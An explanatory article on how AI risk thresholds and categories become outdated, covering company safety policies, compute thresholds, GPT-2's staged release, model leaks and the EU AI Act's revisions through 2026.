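# How quickly AI risk categories and thresholds have gone out of date

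## What it means for a risk threshold to go out of date

In AI policy, a risk threshold is a line that a company or government draws in advance to mark when an AI system becomes dangerous enough to need different treatment. The practice goes back to at least 2019, when the American developer OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2, and it spread quickly after 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies of this kind, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The European Union and California have made such policies part of their rules for large developers.

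AI models have improved so fast over the same years that some of these thresholds no longer serve their intended purpose. "Out of date" can describe several kinds of failure, but some events that look like failures are thresholds working as planned.

### Why anyone draws a line in advance

Most company policies rest on a conditional promise. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes it as a commitment that, if a model has capability X, the developer will delay it until safeguards Y are in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure that users cannot get that advice from it and that terrorists cannot steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

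The case for committing to a threshold early is that dangerous abilities may appear quickly, while safeguards take a long time to build. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, described its own policy as an attempt to deal with risks that did not exist when the company wrote it. An early commitment also has a political advantage. Someone who expects the capability next year and someone who expects it never to arrive can both sign, since the sceptic expects to do little more than some testing. A threshold also gives test designers something definite to test for.

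The Carnegie piece promoted the idea but warned that many current tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived in another year or two, and that the most important risks might be ones nobody had yet thought of. It argued that a badly placed threshold can still be useful, because the same safeguard often covers several dangers. For example, strong security around a model's weights helps against threats that no policy lists.

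### The kinds of line

The simplest threshold is a release decision, in which a developer either judges a particular model too dangerous to publish or publishes it in steps while watching for misuse (staged release).

A risk category is a named kind of danger that a policy or law tracks, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Choosing the categories already involves setting a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a danger to meet five criteria before it joins the company's main list. There must be a plausible path to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company must be able to measure the relevant capability, and at least one credible scenario must reach that level of harm. The harm must be out of reach with the tools available in 2021, and it must be either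 immediate or impossible to remedy. The main list therefore excludes dangers that build up slowly or that nobody can yet measure, though OpenAI keeps a second list for research.

Compute thresholds are the most exact kind of risk threshold. Training compute is the number of calculations chips perform while training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled; operations per second would be the car's speed. A thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the amount above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk".

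Regulators like this measure because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can in principle check it afterwards. A threshold this high also exempts universities and small firms, since runs of that size cost many millions of dollars. But training compute is only loosely connected to danger. Although a model's overall error falls fairly smoothly as compute rises, particular abilities can improve suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance rose sharply only at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The article therefore recommends using a compute threshold as a first filter, followed by closer examination. American export controls on AI chips take a similar approach one step earlier, using the chip's performance as the measure.

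A capability threshold is a written description of an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison contain such thresholds. OpenAI uses two levels. For biology, a model reaches "High" when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and "Critical" when, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Setting these thresholds remains a matter of judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found no clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable or for linking capabilities to a level of risk.

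Developers then use trigger tests to decide whether a model has the ability in the threshold. The ideal test for weapons advice, as the Carnegie piece describes it, would give people without expertise basic equipment and access to the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group who had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers usually substitute a much easier test, often a set of exam questions in biology or chemistry. If a model fails the easier test, it can hardly manage the real task, and the developer can rule out the danger. The developer learns little from a pass, because knowing the answers is a long way from producing a weapon. Some policies therefore leave a buffer, introducing safeguards when the tests suggest that the ability is near.

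### Five ways a line goes out of date

A risk threshold goes out of date most clearly when a model crosses it sooner than the people who set it had planned for. In April 2025 OpenAI left the safeguards for its Critical level to be specified later. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that its model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and had paused part of the work on the model.

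A risk threshold can also lose its purpose when other developers reach the same capability, because withholding one model then no longer limits access to that capability. OpenAI withheld the largest GPT-2 model in February 2019, and outside researchers had built a comparable one before the company released its own that November. The Carnegie piece predicted that this would be the general pattern, because as any given capability gets cheaper to produce, more developers can afford it and it becomes less likely that all of them follow the same rules.

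A risk threshold can go out of date when the quantity it measures stops tracking the danger. Researchers cited in the law journal article estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. An ability that needs 10^25 FLOP today would then need only about 6 × 10^23 in three years, and a model with that ability would fall well below a 10^25 threshold. Many refinements made after the main training run improve a model as much as five times the training compute would, and a few as much as twenty times. Developers can also use more compute while the model is answering a question, which a training threshold does not count. A fixed threshold can also become too broad, because more and more ordinary models exceed it as chips get cheaper.

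Tests fail differently, by saturating, which means that models score so high that the results no longer tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common this is across 60 language benchmarks. They divided the gap between the best and the fifth-best model by the error they would expect from a test of that size. If this ratio is R, their index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the error. The index was 0.7 or higher on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and already on 42.9 per cent of those less than two years old. It measures only how close the leading models' scores are, so it can also flag a test on which they are all stuck at a middling score. Where a test is sound, saturation may simply mean that models have mastered the task.

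Even when a model passes a trigger test because it really has the ability being tested, the developer can no longer use that test to rule anything out. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests the company could run, and it could not make a strong argument either that the risk was low or that it was high.

Finally, a danger may arise that no category covers. In METR's comparison, only the policies of Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA named manipulation as a threat, so a dangerously manipulative model would not cross any named threshold at most of the other companies. Developers have known about this weakness for some time. An earlier Anthropic policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), described its thresholds as "our current understanding of the most pressing catastrophic risks" and allowed for more.

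### Lifetime and revision lag

Two measurements make lines as different as these comparable. A line's lifetime runs from its adoption to the first event that made it out of date. Its revision lag runs from that event to the change in the rule.

Suppose a regulator adopts a compute threshold on 1 March 2024. On 1 September 2025, a developer releases a model that has the dangerous ability the regulator had in mind but was trained with less compute than the threshold. The regulator amends the rule on 1 March 2026. The threshold's lifetime is eighteen months and the revision lag is six months, so the threshold was out of date for a quarter of its two years in force. If the regulator had reviewed the threshold every March, it would have found nothing wrong in 2025 and would have caught the failure six months late in 2026.

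In real cases, even the date of adoption can be unclear. On 18 August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI thought its framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The framework was then 32 months old counting from December 2023, or 16 months old counting from its second version in April 2025. It is safer to date each threshold separately than to date the whole document, using 32 months for a threshold that the 2025 revision left unchanged and 16 for one that it introduced.

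The date of failure can also be uncertain. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle questions that its quick biology tests could not, and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. If evidence of a failure arrives months after the failure, the measured lifetime is too long.

A line that still stands has no lifetime yet, only a minimum. Take three thresholds, one of which failed after 10 months and another after 14, while the last is still sound at 30. Averaging the two failures gives 12 months. Counting the survivor at its present age raises the average to 18, and even that is a floor, because the survivor is still running. (Statisticians call such an observation censored.)

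Failed thresholds also get more news coverage than those that hold, so people tend to overestimate how often thresholds fail. If ten out of forty thresholds have failed, and people remember eight of the failures but only two of the thresholds that held, the failure rate among those they remember is 80 per cent, while the true rate is 25 per cent. A threshold that has held for years is not necessarily sound either, because one set far above anything developers can build will hold without being tested.

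### Reached, out of date and loosened

Reaching a threshold is often a sign that it worked. Anthropic activated stricter safeguards in May 2025 under its if-then policy. A month later, as its models approached the High level for biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards and wider testing. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first of the company's models to meet the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity (*Safety overview*, 2026). In each case, a model approached or reached a threshold and the developer changed what it was doing, whether or not the protections were good enough.

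A risk threshold is out of date when applying it exactly as written would no longer identify dangerous systems early enough to act. A threshold can be both reached and out of date, and OpenAI's experience in 2026 comes close to that. OpenAI slowed down and added safeguards because of its Critical threshold, but it also concluded that it needed to go beyond its current framework because the risks of training and testing models internally were also growing.

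Loosening for convenience means relaxing a threshold that still marks the danger, because keeping it has become expensive or awkward. The law journal article mentions two good reasons to relax a compute threshold: adequate protective measures may have become available, or models of that size may have turned out to be safe. Outsiders usually see only the new wording and have to guess the reason for the change.

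Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven developers' safety policies and found that 75 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Where a developer had published an account of its revision, the account did not clearly identify 64 per cent of all material changes, and did not mention 30 per cent even in general terms. Google DeepMind, for example, had illustrated its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. It removed that figure and kept only the phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates", while its announcement said it had sharpened its capability levels. Zhu coded the changes with the help of language models and no second human coder. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, so the 75 per cent figure does not show how often developers loosened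 commitments for convenience.

The order of events helps show whether a developer revised a threshold because it had gone out of date or for another reason. If a failure with a known date came before the revision, and the new rule fixes that failure, the developer was probably catching up. A relaxation with no such failure before it needs another explanation. Some cases are mixed. When Anthropic restructured its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, its reasons included inconclusive tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that one company could hardly achieve alone. Only the first of these is a case of a threshold going out of date.

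## Models held back from release, 2019 to 2023

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it, but declined to publish the full version, although AI researchers at the time usually put their trained models online. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI published a version with 124 million and withheld the larger ones, the training code and most of the data.

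### What OpenAI feared

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) named four kinds of misuse: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. The worry was that a program that produced passable English would let people produce in bulk, and at lower cost, what they could already write by hand. GPT-2 was far from reliable, though. Some samples described fires burning under water, and OpenAI usually needed a few tries to get a good one. Even on subjects that the training data covered heavily, such as Brexit, only about half the samples were reasonable.

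OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that other researchers could reproduce the work, but said that holding the model back would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months.

OpenAI had therefore set a review date from the start, but had not stated a condition for release. In May it listed the factors it was weighing, without putting a number on any of them. They included how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others would publish replicas, and how much demand there was for harmless uses.

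### Nine months of staged release

The May update also introduced a staged release, in order of size. The 355-million-parameter model came out that month, the 774-million model on 20 August and the full model on 5 November. (Early announcements give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million because OpenAI had miscounted.) Four research institutions studied GPT-2 under formal partnerships. OpenAI's standard agreement barred partners from sharing the model and required them to submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher.

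*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2. OpenAI sorted possible abusers into amateurs, programmers capable of building something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-backed hackers. It then monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, seemingly mostly because of press coverage, but the discussion had declined by mid-May. Those involved showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI found no clear sharing of malicious code. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out misuse by state-backed groups, which rarely plan in public. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

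Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether readers believed the model's output. In their early work, a person picked the model's best news stories. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group of readers found these stories credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. A later study used stories that had not been hand-picked and scored their credibility out of ten. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Readers often noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

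OpenAI treated the small size of the last step, 0.19 points after a step of 0.65, as a reason to publish the full model. This argument is weak because comparing the full model with one OpenAI had released eleven weeks earlier does not settle whether either was safe. A developer that always used its latest release as the baseline could publish any series of models, however capable, as long as each step was small.

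Detecting model-written text was harder than the headline accuracy suggests. A simple classifier classified 88 per cent of samples correctly for the smallest model and 74 per cent for the largest, where guessing would give 50. OpenAI's best detector reached about 95 per cent on the full model, but in August the company had estimated that a working system would probably need 99.9 per cent or more. To see why, suppose that a model wrote 100 of the 10,000 posts on a forum, and that the detector is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of post. It catches 95 of the model's posts but also flags 495 posts by people, so about five in six of the posts it flags are by people.

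Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four sets of extremist writing and found that it could produce consistent propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, anarchists and Marxists. By November OpenAI had much better evidence than in February that people could misuse GPT-2. It published the model anyway, mainly because it had seen many useful applications and almost no sign of actual misuse.

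### Replicas and larger models

Other people were already building copies of GPT-2. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had trained a full-size copy and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had already published a model slightly larger than the biggest one OpenAI had released.

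Leahy changed his mind within about a week, after conversations with OpenAI staff and with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. He still held most of his original views about GPT-2, but he was persuaded that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers should be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns by then. His copy also turned out to be poor. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 109, against 8.6 for OpenAI's model. Withholding it therefore kept very little from anyone, and his decision matters as evidence about the norm of respecting other researchers' safety concerns.

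By 20 August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. A few days later, two master's students at Brown University became the first to publish a full-size copy.

*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how the two students built their own version of OpenAI's model with no previous experience of language models. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, as OpenAI had done. Training took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google donated. Their model performed similarly to OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried. People were still downloading the students' replacement dataset close to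 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

Once the Brown weights were online, holding back the original no longer kept the capability from anyone who wanted it, but OpenAI did so for about ten more weeks. In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a slightly larger model that gave users more control over the text. OpenAI acknowledged in November that larger models had come out since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

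Poor communication made the decision harder. The Brown team tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions and failed. OpenAI usually could not find out how far other groups had got, and before the announcement it did not know whether or how quickly other laboratories would build something similar. This mattered because the value of withholding a model depends on how long it will be before somebody else publishes one.

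### The falling price of a copy

OpenAI's original training run used 32 of Google's AI chips for a week. At the cloud price of the time, $8 an hour per chip, that comes to about $43,000. A few years later, training a model that matched the original on the benchmark hobbyists now use cost less than a restaurant meal for two.

The figures come from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who maintains *nanochat*, free software for training small language models. He counts a model as equal to GPT-2 when its average score on 22 tests beats the original's. In January 2026 he trained such a model in about three hours on one machine with eight NVIDIA H100 chips, for about $73. Willison (2026) quotes his calculation that the cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or roughly 2.5-fold each year. By 4 March, contributors to *nanochat* had cut the time to about two hours and the cost to $48, or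 closer to $15 on discounted spare cloud capacity. At $48, the cost has fallen about 900-fold since 2019.

A $20 figure that circulated in 2024 is for the smallest version of GPT-2 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*), which OpenAI never withheld. The 22-test average does not measure how convincing a model's fake news would be.

If this trend continues, high training costs can keep a capability scarce only for a limited time. At 2.5-fold a year, the cost halves about every nine months. A model that cost $10 million to train would cost about $100,000 to match after five years, if the rate held for larger models. It may not, because small models are easier to experiment on and Karpathy's project attracts people who enjoy speed records. In 2019, however, training a copy of GPT-2 cost $43,000, which companies and students with a generous sponsor could already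 afford.

### Image generators and LLaMA

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022. It ran the system on its own computers, at first gave access to a small group of users, and blocked violent, sexual and political images. On 20 July it began inviting a million people from the waiting list.

Stability AI, a London company, also began with a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but planned to publish the weights afterwards. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Stability AI officially released the model to the public on 22 August 2022, under a licence that forbade harmful uses and with a filter for explicit images that users could remove by editing a line or two of code. OpenAI dropped the DALL-E 2 waiting list on 28 September. It credited better safety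 systems, though competition may also have played a part.

OpenAI kept DALL-E 2's weights private, which let it continue filtering what its own customers made. But the restriction didn't keep photorealistic fakes out of circulation, because from August 2022 people could make them on their own computers without any filter.

Meta's restrictions on LLaMA failed sooner, after about a week. Meta announced this family of language models, with between 7 and 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied, for non-commercial use. On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta had given the files to many people, so one leaked copy was enough to make the models public without a rival having to replicate them. Solaiman and colleagues had noted in 2019 that each additional partner raises the chance of a premature release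 through a hack or a leak. Meta published the successor, Llama 2, on 18 July 2023 and allowed most companies to use it commercially.

| Restricted model | Restriction began | What overtook it | Lifetime | Developer's own change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | 14 February 2019 | Brown replica, late August 2019 | about 6 months | full release, 5 November 2019 |
| DALL-E 2 | 6 April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, 22 August 2022 | about 4½ months | open sign-up, 28 September 2022 |
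| Stable Diffusion weights | August 2022 | leak | 12 days | public release, 22 August 2022 |
| LLaMA weights | 24 February 2023 | leak, 3 March 2023 | 7 days | more open successor, 18 July 2023 |

Four cases that people remember because they failed are a biased sample. The restriction on GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only as a hosted service from June 2020, lasted longer. Its weights never became public, and an international group of researchers didn't publish BLOOM, an open model of about the same size, until July 2022. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and was much more expensive to reproduce, which probably explains most of the difference. The lag between closed and open models has since become one of the more useful early signals for anyone setting a threshold.

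### Publicity, or practice for later

Academics in the field reacted mostly negatively when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019, according to Howard (2019) in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. They thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it back only to attract the press. In tweets from the same days, collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science, and Mark Riedl said that secrecy inflated the model's importance and prevented anyone from checking it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up.

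The Brown replica showed that part of this criticism was right, because secrecy could not contain a model that two newcomers could rebuild in six months. The charge about motive is harder to judge. OpenAI got enormous publicity, but it also paid for nine months of work that a publicity stunt would not have needed, and it carried out the promised review on time. The Foundation's complaint now looks strongest, because the measurements of credibility and detection that might have justified the decision came months after it.

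Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because the best tools for spotting fake text were the models that wrote it. OpenAI's results partly contradict him. Its best detector used RoBERTa, a model designed to analyse text, which beat a GPT-2 of equal capacity. Training such a detector requires samples of GPT-2's writing, and OpenAI had published about 250,000 for each model size and setting in May, so outside researchers could do much of this work without GPT-2's weights.

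Defenders of holding back GPT-2 cared less about that model than about the ones that would follow. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could not continue sustainably unless researchers considered how their releases could be misused. Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, doubted that the staged release had done much good, because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, but thought it might set a useful precedent.

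Other developers followed OpenAI's example for a while. In 2019, Grover's developers released their model in stages, Hugging Face kept some of its language models private, and the Israeli company AI21 released only a model of a size that was already publicly available. Two years later, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that independent auditors examine models during a staged release, with a neutral board deciding who gets early access so that auditors could be critical without fear of losing it. But the norm was voluntary, and Stability AI, which disagreed with it, was free to ignore it. Vetted access returned in 2026 with restricted cyber models, whose developers had far stronger evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019.

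### Which harms came, and when

In 2024 Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, looked back at OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in his newsletter, *Import AI*. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him arguing that harms forecast from a sound understanding of a technology do eventually arrive, but that forecasters are bad at predicting their timing, scale and severity. He compared GPT-2 to time travel, because OpenAI had spent a great deal to do early what would soon be cheap and easy. He thought the model's novelty had clouded everyone's judgement of it, including his own.

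The four misuses that OpenAI listed in 2019 fit this description fairly well, with years between the warning and the first widely documented cases:

- **Misleading news articles.** In May 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported 49 sites that appeared to consist almost entirely of AI-written articles.
- **Spam and phishing.** In July 2023 security researchers described WormGPT, a tool that criminals could rent to write fraudulent emails. Its seller said it ran on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. GPT-J came from EleutherAI, a group that Connor Leahy had helped to found a year after he decided against publishing his GPT-2.
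- **Impersonation.** In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in an imitation of President Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the primary. This was cloned speech, which GPT-2 could not produce.
- **Faked posts on social media.** In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had shut down five covert influence operations, with links to Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models. It found that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result.

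The gaps run from a little over four years to a little over five. They are measured to the date when misuse was discovered, and less visible misuse may well have started earlier, particularly by the state-backed groups that OpenAI could not observe in 2019. But the tools involved were all either much more capable than GPT-2 or of a different kind. Anyone who used the 2019 forecast to decide how long to keep GPT-2 private would have held it back for years without benefit, and would still have had no rule for the later models that criminals and propagandists used.

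This made Clark wary of proposals to license AI developers or to make open models harder to release. In the extract that *GPT2, Five Years On* reproduces, he calls policy "a ratchet" because governments seldom give back powers, so a law based on a confident forecast can outlast the forecast. The argument applies less to what OpenAI did in 2019, because a company can easily reverse its own decision, and OpenAI reversed this one in nine months. Clark also admits that if models keep improving as he expects, strong regulation may be necessary, and waiting for certainty would do harm too. The only recommendation from February 2019 that he still endorsed without reservation was that governments should routinely measure what AI systems can do and how far they have spread.

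## Risk tiers in the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

A European Union law is harder to change than a company's decision about its own model, because the European Commission has to propose the change and both the elected Parliament and the Council of member state governments have to agree on the text. The Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in April 2021. Legislators have since had to add provisions for general-purpose models and for software that alters photographs to make people appear naked, because the original risk tiers did not handle either.

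### Sorting AI by its intended purpose

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) assigned systems to risk tiers mainly by the use their makers intended. The Commission proposed banning a few uses outright, including social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. A larger group counted as high-risk, either as safety components of products such as medical devices or because they were listed in Annex III. Makers of high-risk systems would have to control data quality, keep records, provide for human oversight and assess each system before selling it.

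The only duty for chatbots and deepfakes was transparency, which meant telling people they were talking to a machine or looking at artificial content. All other AI was free of new duties. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a summary of the proposal, gives exam scoring as an example of high risk and spam filters as an example of minimal risk.

The Commission borrowed the method of classifying a system by its intended purpose from product safety law, and it suits a program that does one job. Both the regulator and the company selling software for ranking job applicants know that it is a recruitment tool. But people can use a large language model to rank applicants or write poems, even if its developer intended neither. Under the 2021 draft, a small firm that turned such a model into a recruitment tool would have had all the high-risk duties, including responsibility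 for training data it had never seen, while the model's developer would have had none.

This problem was foreseeable, since OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since June 2020, ten months before the proposal. The Commission expected technology to change, and asked for powers to add high-risk uses within set areas and to update a list of AI techniques. Neither power would have let the Commission change the decision to classify systems by intended purpose, which was one of the fundamental choices it had called "future-proof".

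### A separate tier for general-purpose models

Governments noticed the problem within months. In comments circulated in November 2021 as the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Belgium pointed out that people can repurpose AI systems. On 29 November, Slovenia, which was chairing the Council's negotiations, proposed a solution in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021). The proposed text would have stated that general-purpose systems had no intended purpose, and that selling or using one triggered none of the Act's requirements. This made the draft consistent but exempted the models that would soon matter most.

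OpenAI released ChatGPT a year and a day later, on 30 November 2022. The governments had already changed course. The Council adopted its position on 6 December, too soon for it to be a response to ChatGPT. That position applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. It left the details to a later Commission act, and developers could avoid these requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in their instructions.

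Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 went further. It placed duties on developers of "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and can be adapted by others to many tasks, regardless of how the models were eventually used. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation instead, but Parliament and the Council agreed on a version of these duties in December.

The final law has a separate tier for general-purpose models alongside its tiers for uses. Developers of these models must document them, give information to the companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "systemic risk", and developers of models with that status must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report incidents and secure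 the model.

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its chapter on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025 (Future of Life Institute, *EU AI Act AI Office responsibilities infographic*, 2024). The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

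If the 2021 tiers went out of date when ChatGPT appeared, they lasted 19 months. From that date, the revision lag was 20 months to the new law's entry into force, 32 months to the first duties and 44 months to the first enforcement powers. ChatGPT's release is a late date to choose, though. Slovenia's text shows that negotiators knew by November 2021 that the tiers had no place for these models. Counting from then cuts the lifetime to seven months and adds a year to each lag. Counting from GPT-3, the scheme was already out of date when the Commission proposed it.

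The 2021 tiers were, fortunately, still a draft when they proved inadequate, so negotiators could rewrite them. If negotiators had finished in the summer of 2022, the new law would have had no provisions for the model underlying ChatGPT, and the EU would have needed a second law to add them.

### The ban on nudification apps

The second repair came after the Act became law. The 2021 proposal required deepfakes to be labelled, and the final Act kept that approach. A label does little for a person whose photograph someone has turned into a realistic nude, because the harm does not depend on viewers believing the picture is real.

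At the start of 2026, users of the social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to make nudified pictures of people who had not consented. The Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) traces the EU's ban on such apps to the worldwide outrage that followed. The EU was already negotiating an amendment to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission had proposed on 19 November 2025 to simplify the Act and delay parts of it. Parliament added the ban to its version in March 2026, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The amendment entered into force on 27 July.

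The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It justified the ban by citing technological and social developments since the Act's adoption, including the widespread use of these tools.

The wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), departs from the 2021 method. A company may not sell a system intended to make such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatably produces it without significant technical modification. A user breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. A test of intended purpose alone would have covered the specialised apps but not Grok, which is a general chatbot,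 while the test of foreseeable results covers both.

The safeguards must also match the state of the art, so the standard can rise without another amendment. This wording may stay current longer than a list of forbidden products, but companies will have to learn from regulators and courts which safeguards are good enough.

The ban on AI "nudification" began to apply on 2 December 2026. The next day, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge enforcement, and because the category plainly covers these sites, their continued availability is not evidence against it.

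### How the two repairs compare

| Step | General-purpose models | Nudification systems |
|---|---|---|
| Event that exposed the gap | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Grok images, January 2026 |
| Political agreement | December 2023, after 12 months | May 2026, after 4 months |
| New rule in force | August 2024, after 20 months | July 2026, after about 7 months |
| New rule applies | August 2025, after 32 months | December 2026, after about 11 months |

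The second fix took about a third as long as the first. It was narrower, since legislators were banning a practice that almost nobody would defend in public, whereas the rules for general-purpose models affected the main products of some of the world's largest companies. They also had a suitable bill available and a deadline of 2 August 2026, when the Act's main high-risk rules would have started to apply without the amendment. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) notes that the EU published the change nine days before that date.

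When a future gap appears, politicians may not have a bill they urgently need to pass. The comparison also depends on counting from a scandal. The DeepNude app, which made fake nude images from photographs of women, appeared in June 2019, nearly two years before the Commission's proposal. The ban entered into force 47 months after Stable Diffusion's weights became public in August 2022. That is more than twice as long as the fix for general-purpose models took, counted from ChatGPT's release.

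EU legislators responded much faster to public outrage than to the capability itself. A directive of May 2024 had already told member states to make it a crime to create and publish such images, but it did not target the makers of the tools. Legislators finished the AI Act in the same months, when the tools were already in wide use, and still put deepfakes in the transparency tier.

### High-risk rules that have yet to apply

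The same amendment postponed the Act's largest set of duties. The rules for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and exam scoring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission proposed these categories in April 2021, more than six and a half years before the first group of rules will take effect and more than seven years before the second.

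In the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which would have made compliance needlessly expensive. They did not claim that the categories were wrong. Nobody has had to comply with the threshold yet, and by the definitions used here, the delay counts neither as the threshold going out of date nor as a relaxation of where it lies.

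High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers further units of the same model. Postponing the first start date by sixteen months therefore lets more products stay outside the rules, even after the rules begin. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

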